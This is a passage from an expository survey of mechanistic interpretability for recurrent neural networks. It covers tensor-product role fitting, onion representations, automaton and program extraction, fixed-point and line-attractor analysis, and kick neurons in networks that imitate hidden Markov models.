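Now suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), and b is (1, 0). CA becomes (8, 2) and AC becomes (6, −2). You can't read the letters directly from these numbers, but the structure is still there. Changing the first letter from C to A always adds (−4, −2), whatever the second letter is. For example, changing CA to AA takes (8, 2) to (4, 0), and changing CB to AB takes (9, 1) to (5, −1).

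Because W can be any matrix, the description doesn't depend on which coordinates the network learned. If the structural role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, a linear operation can recover each filler exactly.

### A formula in place of the encoder

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether ordinary recurrent networks learn such vectors without anyone building them in. Their method is now called DISCOVER. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, some of the same researchers applied it to GRUs that reverse lists of letters:

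1. Train a pair of GRUs. The encoder reads a list of one to six letters, and its final hidden state of 64 numbers passes to the decoder, which outputs the list in reverse. All ten trained copies reversed every test list correctly.
2. Choose a set of structural roles, such as positions counted from the right, and label every letter in every list.
3. Keep the GRUs fixed and fit the filler vectors, the structural role vectors, W and b, so that the formula's vector is as close as possible to the encoder's final state.
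4. Give the formula's vector to the decoder, without further training, and count the lists that it reverses completely correctly.

The fit in the third step doesn't use the decoder's answers, so the fourth step is a separate test. When positions were counted from both ends, the lowest accuracy across the ten copies was 99.98%, even though the formula that replaced the encoder has no recurrence or nonlinearity.

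McCoy and colleagues had compared six sets of structural roles on lists of up to six digits. The table shows the percentage of lists that the decoder handled correctly when given the formula's vector. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

| Structural roles | Role of the 5 in 3, 5, 8, 2 | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | 87 | 6 | 27 | 90 |
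| Position from the right | third from last | 11 | 99 | 18 | 90 |
| Position from both ends | second and third from last | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Neighbours | between 3 and 8 | 28 | 18 | 63 | 88 |
| Position in a tree | depends on the tree | 25 | 20 | 36 | 89 |
| No order | same as every other digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

The best set of roles depends on the task. Positions counted from the left fit copying much better than positions counted from the right, and the opposite is true for reversing. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and for that task a formula that ignores order does almost as well as any other.

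Positions from both ends include positions from the left and positions from the right, so they should always fit at least as well as either alone. On reversing, positions from the right reach 99% on their own, so the success of positions from both ends doesn't show that the GRU also stores positions from the left. In general, a successful replacement shows that the description contains everything the decoder uses, but the description may contain more than the state does. The evidence for positions from both ends is strongest for interleaving, where positions from one end alone are not enough.

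Having more parameters to fit doesn't explain the success. In the letter tasks, structural roles based on neighbours fitted worse than roles based on position from both ends, even though there are 729 possible neighbour roles and only 21 positional ones.

McCoy and colleagues also combined different kinds of encoder and decoder. Tree positions fitted best whenever the decoder produced its output as a tree, whichever encoder had read the list. So the way a network organises its state seems to depend more on the decoder than on the encoder. None of the six sets of positions fitted networks whose decoder worked in both directions. Those networks may use positions that the researchers did not think of, or no tensor product structure at all.

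### Changing one letter at a time

Replacing the whole state doesn't show whether each pair of filler and structural role has its own effect. To test this, researchers can subtract one pair's vector from the real state and add another's. For a GRU trained to reverse sequences that has read Q, M, Z, they might subtract the vector for "Z in last place" and add the one for "U in last place". The decoder should then output U, M, Q. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports near-perfect accuracy for such edits on copying, reversing and interleaving.

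The formula could in principle have a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of letter and position. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula to lists that left out some combinations, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained several of them. A formula with no systematic way of combining letters and positions could do no better than put the unfamiliar letters in random order, which succeeds one time in six for three letters. The formula did much better than this for GRUs on all three tasks, although the results varied between runs in some cases.

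Networks trained on natural sentences gave much weaker results. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to four sentence encoders and compared a classifier's answers on the real vectors with its answers on the formula's vectors. A formula that ignored word order did about as well as any other on sentiment, paraphrase and similarity. Structure helped for some encoders when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one tree-based encoder, the answers agreed 76% of the time when the formula used tree positions and 58% when it ignored order. As with sorting, the networks may not have learned to store structure because their training tasks rarely required it.

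### Learning the structural roles

In all these tests, someone had to guess the structural roles in advance. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) removed this step with a method called ROLE. The paper applied ROLE to a GRU trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network translates into actions. For instance, "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and jump. The GRU had 100 hidden units and translated 98.5% of test commands correctly.

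ROLE has a dictionary of 50 structural role vectors, which start without meanings. A separate LSTM reads the command and, for each word, outputs weights that say how much of each vector to use. A penalty pushes it towards choosing one vector per word. The researchers train the LSTM, all the vectors, W and b together, to match the GRU's final hidden state. They then pass the resulting vectors to the GRU's decoder:

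| Structural roles | Commands translated correctly |
|---|---|
| Learned, with blends | 94.8% |
| Learned, one per word, formula fitted again | 92.4% |
| Learned, one per word, formula not fitted again | 81.7% |
| Neighbours | 44.0% |
| Position from both ends | 10.7% |
| Position from the right | 7.0% |
| Position from the left | 6.7% |
| No order | 4.5% |
| Position in a tree | 4.3% |

In the second row, accuracy hardly falls when each word has exactly one structural role. This result is the most important one for a symbolic account, because a blend of 50 vectors could carry fine numerical detail that no symbol expresses.

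ROLE labels these structural roles with numbers, so Soulos and colleagues had to work out what they meant. Role 30 always goes to the word "and". Role 17 appears only in commands that contain "after", usually on that word. The decoder could use these two roles to determine whether a command has one or two subcommands and in which order to carry them out. In "jump left after walk twice", "left" gets role 8 as the last word before "after", and "twice" gets role 46 as the last word of the command. These positions matter because "twice" and "thrice" occur there.

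Soulos and colleagues handwrote rules that correctly predicted every structural role in 98.7% of test commands. Without such rules, they would have explained one recurrent network using another, ROLE.

They then edited the network's real hidden states. The command "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" makes the network output three rounds of turning right twice and jumping, followed by two rounds of turning left and running. When they replaced "run" with "look" in the hidden state, the two runs became looks and nothing else changed. They then replaced "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice" and "opposite" with "around". The output was correct after every edit, even when it had to become much longer. They did not swap "and" and "after", because these words change the structural roles of other words.

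All of this concerns the state after the last word. The formula doesn't explain how the GRU builds that state, and Soulos and colleagues leave the question of how each new word changes it for later work.

### Storing order by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás et al. (2024) found small GRUs that store a list of symbols but lack the structure one would naturally look for, a separate subspace for each position. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Each network receives its own previous output as input while repeating.

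The researchers first looked for a rotation of the hidden state in which each direction belongs to at most one position. They copied the directions for some positions from one sequence's state into another's, and counted the swap as a success only if the whole output changed as it should. When this failed for many networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. A network could use stored pairs by finding the pair that begins with its last output and producing that pair's second symbol.

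The third row of the table gives the results for a different kind of edit, based on magnitude:

| Successful edits (%) | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The networks with 48 and 64 units repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so they must have stored the order somehow. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the update gates in a 64-unit network, which control how much new content enters each unit, all closed gradually over the sequence. Each symbol therefore entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In a 1,024-unit network, different gates shut sharply at different positions, so different units kept different symbols.

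A small example shows how scale can store order. Let symbol a have the direction (1, 0) and symbol b the direction (0, 1), and multiply each new symbol by 0.4 times the previous scale. The sequence b, a, a gives

1 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (0.56, 1)

To repeat the sequence:

1. The second number is larger, so output b. Subtract b at scale 1, leaving (0.56, 0).
2. The first number is larger, so output a. Subtract a at scale 0.4, leaving (0.16, 0).
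3. The first number is still larger, so output a again.

The factor must be below 0.5 so that each symbol outweighs all the later ones combined. Csordás and colleagues built a simple model with a factor of 0.4, and all five trained versions repeated every validation sequence correctly. They call this an onion representation because each output removes a layer. In the example, the number 0.56 mixes the second and third symbols, and no direction in the state contains the second symbol alone.

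To edit position j under this scheme, they subtract a learned vector for the old symbol and add one for the new symbol, both multiplied by a scale that depends on j:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

This worked in 87% of cases with 64 units, but in only 21% when they fixed the parameters that let the scale change exponentially with position.

The edits also work on large networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network uses the onion scheme. Csordás and colleagues suggest that gates closing one after another resemble a falling scale closely enough for the edit to work. The evidence that small networks use the onion scheme therefore also includes the failed subspace edits and the gates that close gradually. The 128-unit networks fall between the small and large ones, since editing pairs succeeds only about half the time.

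The search for subspaces can work in small states. As a control, the researchers trained GRUs that don't receive their own outputs, which prevents them from peeling off layers in this way. With 64 units, the edits to pairs now succeeded 95% of the time.

A linear probe recovered the full sequence from 1% of the 64-unit states, and a nonlinear one from 4%. A probe that removes each symbol before reading the next recovered it from 97%. The first two were the wrong kind of probe, and their results alone would have wrongly suggested that the information was missing.

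The network likely uses the onion scheme because it has too few units to give each combination of symbol and position its own direction. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but the network has only 64 units. The onion scheme needs only 30 directions, but the network can read the symbols only in a fixed order, and numerical precision limits how many it can store. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs on this one task, so it is unclear how common the scheme is elsewhere.

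The onion scheme still fits the tensor product formula. In the example, the structural role vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. They are not linearly independent, so no linear operation can separate the positions, even though the sum describes the state exactly. A good fit with DISCOVER therefore doesn't show that each position has its own subspace.

### From hidden states to automata

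An older approach describes the hidden state as one of a finite number of discrete states. A finite automaton consists of such states, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, and a label for each state, usually "accept" or "reject". For example, an automaton needs only two states to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

In 1992, Giles and colleagues published an early method for extracting automata from recurrent networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav explain in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) that methods in this tradition divide the space of hidden states into cells and treat each cell as a state of the automaton. These methods start from the cell that contains the network's initial state, feed in each possible symbol and record which cell comes next.

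In 1996, Omlin and Giles made the cells by dividing each hidden unit's range into equal intervals. They demonstrated this on networks with eight units, where two intervals per unit give 256 cells. With 100 units, the same division gives about 10³⁰ cells. Other researchers grouped recorded states into clusters instead, but they had to choose the number of clusters in advance. If a cell contains two states that the network treats differently, these methods cannot detect the mistake.

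Weiss and colleagues begin with a single cell and split it only when the network's behaviour requires it. They use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from labelled strings and counterexamples:

1. The network labels the strings that L* requests, and L* proposes the smallest automaton that fits its answers.
2. The method explores the proposed automaton and the network's cells together, adding one symbol at a time.
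3. Sometimes two strings lead to one cell but to different states of the automaton. Some ending must then make the automaton accept one string and reject the other, so the method adds this ending to both and runs them through the network.
4. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, that string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the cell was too large, and a classifier splits it.

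For instance, suppose the strings "1" and "11" lead to the same cell, but the automaton for even numbers of 1s rejects "1" and accepts "11". If the network also does this, their hidden states belong in different cells.

Each split adds one cell, however many units the network has. Every state in the final automaton is backed by actual inputs on which the network behaves differently. If the process takes too long or produces more than 30,000 states, Weiss and colleagues stop it and keep the latest automaton. Even when it finishes, they can't guarantee that the automaton and the network agree on every string.

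The counterexamples are useful in themselves because they can show that a network has not learned the intended rule. The method produced strings that some networks misclassified despite perfect training and test accuracy on simple languages.

An automaton shows what the network must distinguish, but it doesn't divide the hidden state into parts. If a network stores two independent bits, its automaton has four states but doesn't show that they come from two bits. An automaton also needs more than 300 million states to remember a list of up to six letters, whereas the tensor product formula needs only a vector for each letter and each position.

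### Turning a network into a program

MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Opening the AI black box*, also looks for discrete states, but then tries to express them as separate integers or bits. It trains recurrent networks on an algorithmic task, searches for the smallest one with perfect test accuracy, and converts that network into Python code.

The first obstacle is dense coupling, where every hidden unit affects every other. When the update is linear apart from a constant, MIPS changes the coordinates of the state in several steps:

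1. Whitening rescales the state so that it varies equally in all directions. This makes the next calculation more stable.
2. The Jordan normal form removes as much coupling as possible. For the two-memory network, it would give a matrix with 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Some matrices have too few independent eigenvectors for this, and their variables then form chains, in which each one feeds the next. Complex eigenvalues leave pairs of coupled variables.
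3. A further change of coordinates, which leaves the Jordan form intact, simplifies the input weights.
4. The last two steps remove unnecessary constants and round weights that are within 0.01 of an integer.

One network learned to add up the last five numbers. The table shows the update for each variable in the extracted program, where x is the new number. The output uses the updated values.

| Variable | Without the simplification | With the simplification |
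|---|---|---|
| a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| c | b − e + 8 | b |
| d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

Both programs do the same thing, but only the second has a clear role for each variable. One variable holds the latest number, the next holds the number before it, and so on.

MIPS then records the hidden states and looks for a pattern. States that store integers form a regular grid, which may be stretched and slanted because the network mixes the integers. MIPS finds the grid's spacing and directions and assigns integers to each point. In one dimension, for example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. This step can undo mixing even when the update is not linear.

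States that store bits form clusters instead, with four clusters for two bits. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit values to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four, so this search quickly becomes impractical.

Finally, MIPS tabulates how the integers or bits change with each input and searches for a formula that reproduces the table. When applied to a network that adds binary numbers, MIPS recovered the method taught in school, with one bit for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. Michaud and colleagues then used a program verifier to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not have shown.

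MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so the 30 failures came from the extraction, not the training. At least 15 of the 32 successes involve sums, differences or delayed copies of recent inputs. A linear update can handle all of these, and the change of coordinates is most useful for these tasks.

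Michaud and colleagues say that one of the two main causes of the failures was noise and nonlinearity, which put a few wrong integers in the table for some networks whose hidden states were nearly discrete. This happened with a network trained to compute the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. A person could still recognise the rule from such a table, but MIPS searches for a formula that matches every entry.

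Other networks, trained to report which digit had occurred most often so far, kept the information in continuous values rather than discrete states. MIPS cannot express these values as bits or integers, so Michaud and colleagues suggest adding floating-point variables to the programs for such cases.

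## Reading roles from how the state moves

When a network keeps its information in continuous values, researchers can still describe where its hidden state settles, which directions it drifts along and which disturbances die out. They can then assign roles to these features of its movement. For example, a row of points where the state settles can store a quantity, and the boundary between two such points determines how strong an input must be to change a memory.

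### Finding where the state comes to rest

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the procedure that most later work follows. Let F(h) be the state that follows h under a constant input, often zero. They minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

which is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. (Their own equations use continuous time, where the velocity takes the place of F(h) − h.) The procedure runs as follows:

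1. Run the network on its task and record the hidden states.
2. Start from many of these states and adjust each one to make q as small as possible. The weights stay fixed.
3. Keep the points where q is practically zero, which are fixed points, and those where it is small, which are slow points.
4. Near each point h*, replace the network with its linear approximation, h_t − h* ≈ J(h_(t−1) − h*) + Bx_t. J is the Jacobian for the state, B is the Jacobian for the input, and x_t is any change from the constant input.
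5. Work out the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J.

Starting from recorded states keeps the search in the region the network uses. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started from 10,000 such states.

It may seem easier to let the network run until it stops moving, but a small example shows what that would miss. Take two tanh units with no connection between them:

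h1 ← tanh(2 h1 + x)

h2 ← tanh(0.5 h2)

Without input, this network has three fixed points:

| Fixed point | Eigenvalues | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0) | 0.17 and 0.5 | The state returns |
| (−0.96, 0) | 0.17 and 0.5 | The state returns |
| (0, 0) | 2 and 0.5 | h2 returns, but h1 moves away |

The outer two fixed points are attractors, and together they store one bit. The middle one is a saddle, which attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. The network settles at an attractor from almost any starting state, so running it is unlikely to reveal the saddle. Minimising q finds the saddle if one of the searches starts close enough to it.

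An input flips the bit only if it pushes the state past the saddle. Suppose h1 is at −0.96 and an input arrives for one step. An input of 1 moves h1 to −0.72, still on the negative side of the saddle, so h1 drifts back to −0.96 and the bit is unchanged. An input of 2 moves h1 to 0.08, just past the saddle. From there h1 roughly doubles at first, to 0.17 and 0.32, and ends at 0.96, so the bit has flipped.

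Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a trained network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Searches from 600 recorded states led to 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. As they strengthened the input that flips a bit, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed to the new memory. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so a fixed point doesn't necessarily have a role.

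Slow points matter because a task rarely needs a memory that lasts forever. A 100-unit network that averaged its last two inputs stored them on a two-dimensional sheet made almost entirely of slow points. To test this description, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with its linear approximation at the nearest slow point. The replacement stored a new number well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was less accurate at moving the previous number into its new place, with an error of 0.074. The second error is more than a fifth of the inputs' variance, which was about 0.33 because they were spread evenly between −1 and 1.

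### What the eigenvalues and eigenvectors mean

An eigenvalue λ shows how long the network keeps something. If λ is smaller than 1 in size, a disturbance along the matching direction lasts about

τ = 1/|ln |λ||

steps. That is 1.4 steps for 0.5 and about 100 steps for 0.99. At exactly 1, the disturbance stays forever.

Every eigenvalue has two vectors. The right eigenvector r, the kind that separated the two memories in the earlier example, is the direction in which the network stores something. The left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ and measures how much of an input gets stored. If we scale the vectors so that ℓᵀr = 1, an input x that arrived k steps ago contributes

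λᵏ r (ℓᵀBx)

to the present state. Bx is the immediate push from the input, ℓ determines how much of that push the memory takes in, r is where it goes, and λᵏ is the fraction that remains.

When the eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, ℓ and r point the same way. Otherwise, they can point in different directions. For example, the matrix J with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. For the eigenvalue 1, r is (1, 0) and ℓ is (1, 1). Every state of the form (a, 0) is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line that can store any number. Other states move towards this line, which makes it a line attractor.

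Now compare two inputs, one that pushes the state by (1, 1) and one that pushes it by (1, −1):

| Steps later | After a push of (1, 1) | After a push of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (1.75, 0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| Eventually | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), at first move the state by 1 along the line. The network then doubles the movement from (1, 1) and cancels the movement from (1, −1), matching ℓᵀ(1, 1) = 2 and ℓᵀ(1, −1) = 0. Changing the 0.5 in the first row of J to −0.5 changes ℓ to (1, −1) and swaps the inputs' roles, but leaves the line and the inputs unchanged.

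### Choosing which evidence counts

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, found this mechanism in a trained network. They had taught two monkeys to report either the main direction or the main colour of moving dots, depending on a cue. They then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a context input, and had to output 1 or −1 according to the relevant signal.

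The network had one line attractor for the motion context and another for the colour context. Each line had an attractor at each end, one for each choice, and relevant evidence moved the state along the line towards one of them. To see how the network ignored irrelevant evidence, Mante and colleagues placed the state on a fixed point and gave it a very short pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The network then amplified this movement in the motion context and reversed it in the colour context.

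They named the left eigenvector the selection vector. In each context, it pointed strongly towards the relevant input and was perpendicular to the irrelevant one at every point along the line. The weights were the same in both contexts, but the context input shifted the state to a region where the units had different slopes, which changed the Jacobian and therefore the selection vector.

A probe would find the irrelevant colour in the state, and the colour even briefly moves the state along the direction that stores the choice, but it has almost no influence on the answer.

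The evidence that monkeys use the same mechanism is weaker. Mante and colleagues analysed 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 of small groups in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Strong irrelevant motion changed the activity there more than moderate relevant motion did, although it hardly affected the monkey's choice. This counts against the idea that the brain filters out irrelevant signals before they reach this region, though the colour signal in one monkey was ambiguous. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani later fitted models directly to such recordings in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), and two mechanisms performed equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed with the context, and in the other, the inputs changed subtly. In the formula above, the stored amount is ℓᵀBx, so changing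 either ℓ or B can have the same result.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

Line attractors also appear in networks trained on ordinary text. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. The units of an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews looked impossible to interpret when plotted one by one, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden state.

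The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve roughly aligned with the readout weights. "Amazing" pushed the state towards one end, "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. Consistent with this, the left eigenvector of the slowest direction separated positive words from negative ones at points all along the curve, and the right eigenvector pointed along the curve.

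The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, the network keeps about 84% of the first word's effect along the slowest direction but only 17% along the next two.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network essentially counts positive and negative words. That can't be everything it does, because counting ignores word order and would misread "not bad". A simple classifier that only weighs which words occur reached 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, which gives an idea of how much counting misses. On the IMDB film reviews the classifier did better, at 88.5% against 86.9%, so there the network gained nothing from word order.

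The linear approximation also fails the replacement test that symbolic descriptions have to pass. It predicts each next state with an error of about 10%, but these errors build up over a review, and a network that runs on the approximation alone classifies much worse. This is probably because the approximation is inaccurate, not because adding up evidence is the wrong idea, since a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM.

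Other tasks that involve adding up evidence have similar solutions. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* reports that with N unrelated classes instead of two, the state stays near an attractor of about N − 1 dimensions. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes networks that judge whether one thing causes another. These networks have a separate line attractor for each question, and the left eigenvectors again determine which inputs they add up.

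### Movements that several tasks share

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that networks that perform many tasks reuse sets of fixed points across tasks. They define a dynamical motif as the movement around a set of fixed points that carries out a computation under a particular input.

In Driscoll and colleagues' MemoryPro task, the network sees a direction, remembers it and later responds in that direction. During the memory period, the fixed points form a ring, and the state's position on the ring stores the direction. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring turns so that this position affects the output through the readout weights. To check that it was the same ring in both periods, they changed the input in small steps from its memory-period value to its response-period value, searched for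 fixed points at each step, and found the ring every time.

MemoryAnti requires a response in the direction opposite the stimulus. A network trained on both tasks used the same ring for both, but its activity differed earlier, while the stimulus was on. The task cue shifted an unstable fixed point, so the same stimulus sent the state towards a different stable point in each task. After that, the state's position on the ring matched the coming response. Labelling the ring "stimulus direction" would therefore be wrong, but nobody could detect the mistake from MemoryPro alone, because the stimulus and response directions are the same in that task.

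Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so sharing was not a way of saving space. In networks trained on 15 tasks, two tasks that sort stimuli into categories shared a pair of attractors for remembering the category. But when Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the input from a delayed "anti" task to an immediate "pro" task, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place, so these tasks used different motifs. They caution that another route between the two inputs might have revealed a connection.

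Lesions link the motifs to groups of units. Driscoll and colleagues silenced the cluster that only delayed-response tasks need, then searched for fixed points again. The fixed points of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti changed markedly in the response period but not in the stimulus period. Silencing a cluster for "anti" responses left the fixed points of "pro" tasks almost unchanged. This helps to explain why removing a cluster impairs some tasks and not others, since a task is impaired if it depends on a motif that the lesion damages. The tanh networks also had such clusters in directions that did not align with single units, consistent with the subspaces of Saha and colleagues.

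Motifs can appear suddenly during training. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) studies the moments when fixed points appear, split or change stability. Near such a moment, a few directions dominate what the network learns, so one task can improve abruptly while another gets worse.

### From movement to weights

Fixed points describe how the state moves but not which connections make it move that way. The link is easiest to see in a low-rank network. Suppose the recurrent matrix is W = mnᵀ, the product of a single column and a single row. The recurrent input is then

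Wh = m(nᵀh)

Like a component in parameter decomposition, this matrix reads from one direction, n, and writes to another, m. A matrix of rank R has R such pairs of directions.

In 2018, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic worked out how networks behave when a few such pairs of vectors, m and n, are added to random weights. They choose the vectors rather than fitting them to a trained network, then derive how the state moves from the angles among these vectors, the input weights and the readout weights. A role belongs to a pair. For example, a pair can maintain a value because its n overlaps with its m.

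Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) trained low-rank networks to find out what groups of units add to them. In a rank-one network, each unit has one entry in m, one in n, an input weight and a readout weight, so it is a point in a space of connections. They fitted a small number of Gaussian clouds to these points and tested whether new networks drawn from the clouds could still do the task. One cloud was enough for some simple tasks, while tasks that required flexible responses to the same input needed several. A population's role is to let a cue change the slopes of some units and not others, which alters how strongly the pairs interact. These populations, defined by connections, differ from the clusters of Yang and colleagues, who grouped units by activity.

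Langdon and Engel (2025) fit a small recurrent circuit to a large network. A matrix with perpendicular columns maps the activity of the circuit's few nodes onto the large network's units. The researchers adjust the circuit and matrix together until the two reproduce the units' responses and the task's output. Each role, such as "motion" or "colour context", belongs to a node and its connections. In networks trained on context-dependent choice, they found context nodes that inhibit the irrelevant sensory nodes. This differs from the selection-vector solution, in which the network lets the irrelevant signal in and cancels it afterwards. They then translated individual circuit connections into changes to the large network's weights and confirmed that its behaviour changed as the circuit predicted.

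Most trained networks are not low-rank. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit tanh networks on context-dependent choice without restricting the weights. When they rebuilt one network's recurrent matrix from its largest components, they needed 88 to restore its performance. A component's size was a poor guide to its importance. In one network, adding the 61st component made trials end in the wrong choice, because it slightly changed how the state moves through the region it crosses at the start of a trial.

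They therefore searched for directions by effect instead of size. To remove a direction a from what the weights can write, they compute

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

and measure how far this shifts the next state. At any one state, the direction with the largest effect is that of the recurrent input itself, since removing any other direction removes only part of that input. Krause and colleagues repeated this at more than 100 states along the network's usual paths and combined the results into a ranked list, which they call operative dimensions. The first 15 were enough to restore performance. A similar search over the directions that the weights read from gave 27. Choosing the states at random made the results much worse, so the list depends on where the state goes during the task.

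The method finds operative dimensions without fitting any task variables. It narrows down which parts of the weights matter, but researchers still have to find out what each dimension represents.

### Six units that wait for noise

In all these cases, the fixed points gave a useful outline of the computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose fixed points gave almost no such outline. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. In the simplest model they used, one state nearly always produces output 1, the other nearly always produces output 3, and the chance of switching is 5% per step.

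They trained plain ReLU networks to imitate such models. The networks they analysed had 150 units and received only 100 new random numbers as input at each step. No single output sequence is correct, so the training compared collections of sequences from the network and the model. The trained networks closely matched the models in how often each output occurred and how often one output followed another.

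Without input, the network had only one fixed point, and it went there from every starting state the researchers tried. This is evidence against the idea that the network has one attractor for each hidden state and that noise occasionally moves it from one to the other. With noise, the network's state circled a closed loop, always in the same direction, and slowed down in two regions that corresponded to the two outputs. The size of the loop grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

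Torre and colleagues then ran many short simulations from states around the loop and measured how soon the most likely output changed. This divided the loop into three kinds of zone:

| Zone | Steps until the output changes | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | The state lingers, and different noise leads to different paths |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | A few unstable directions push the state out of the cluster |
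| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves to the other cluster, almost regardless of the noise |

In the network for the two-state model, six units start the switches. Torre and colleagues call them kick neurons. They form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching, and they work together with two larger populations that contain about 70 units:

1. While the state is in a cluster, the kick neurons for leaving it receive strongly negative input, so ReLU keeps them at zero.
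2. The larger populations accumulate the random input. Each excites itself and inhibits the other.
3. Each population also excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other group. As the noise builds up, the input to one group rises to about zero, and the state enters the kick zone.
4. A little more noise takes these kick neurons above zero. They excite one another, inhibit the opposite group and send the state to the other cluster.

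To test this account, the researchers changed the activity of the kick neurons, or the noise that reached them through the larger populations. They compared each run with an unchanged one that had the same starting state and the same random numbers:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The state stays in its cluster |
| Remove the noise to the noise-integrating population | The state stays in its cluster |
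| Double the kick neurons' activity | The state overshoots the other cluster |
| Double the noise to the noise-integrating population | The state overshoots the other cluster |
| Change units outside these populations | The state switches as before |

The last row makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would stop the switching. The first two rows support the proposed order of events, since blocking the noise has the same result as silencing the units it is supposed to trigger. The published results are example 60-step paths and eigenvalue counts. A stricter test would silence one group of three and count the switches in each direction. If the account is right, only one direction should fail.

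The networks reused this mechanism for more complicated models. For a model with three states that can each switch to any other, the network had three loops, one for each pair of states, with the same kinds of zone. For chains of up to five states, the network kept a single loop with two slow regions. It produced the intermediate probabilities by changing the angle between the loop and the readout weights, so the number of slow regions doesn't show how many hidden states the network imitates.

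The search for fixed points missed all this partly because it set the input to zero, and noise drives the mechanism. Adding noise to the linear approximation would not have helped, because noise that averages zero pushes a linear system equally in opposite directions and leaves its average state unchanged. The bend in ReLU breaks this balance. If a unit's total input spends equal time at 1 and −1, its average output is 0.5, although an input of 0 would give 0. Torre and colleagues estimated this effect with a second-order term, which linearisation leaves out, and the kick neurons had some of its largest entries. They found the mechanism by examining the states that the network visits under noise, instead of the state where it rests without noise.

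The target models were simple, with symmetric switching and two or three main outputs, so it is unclear whether networks that imitate richer random behaviour also rely on so few units.

### Changing inputs, long detours and different solutions

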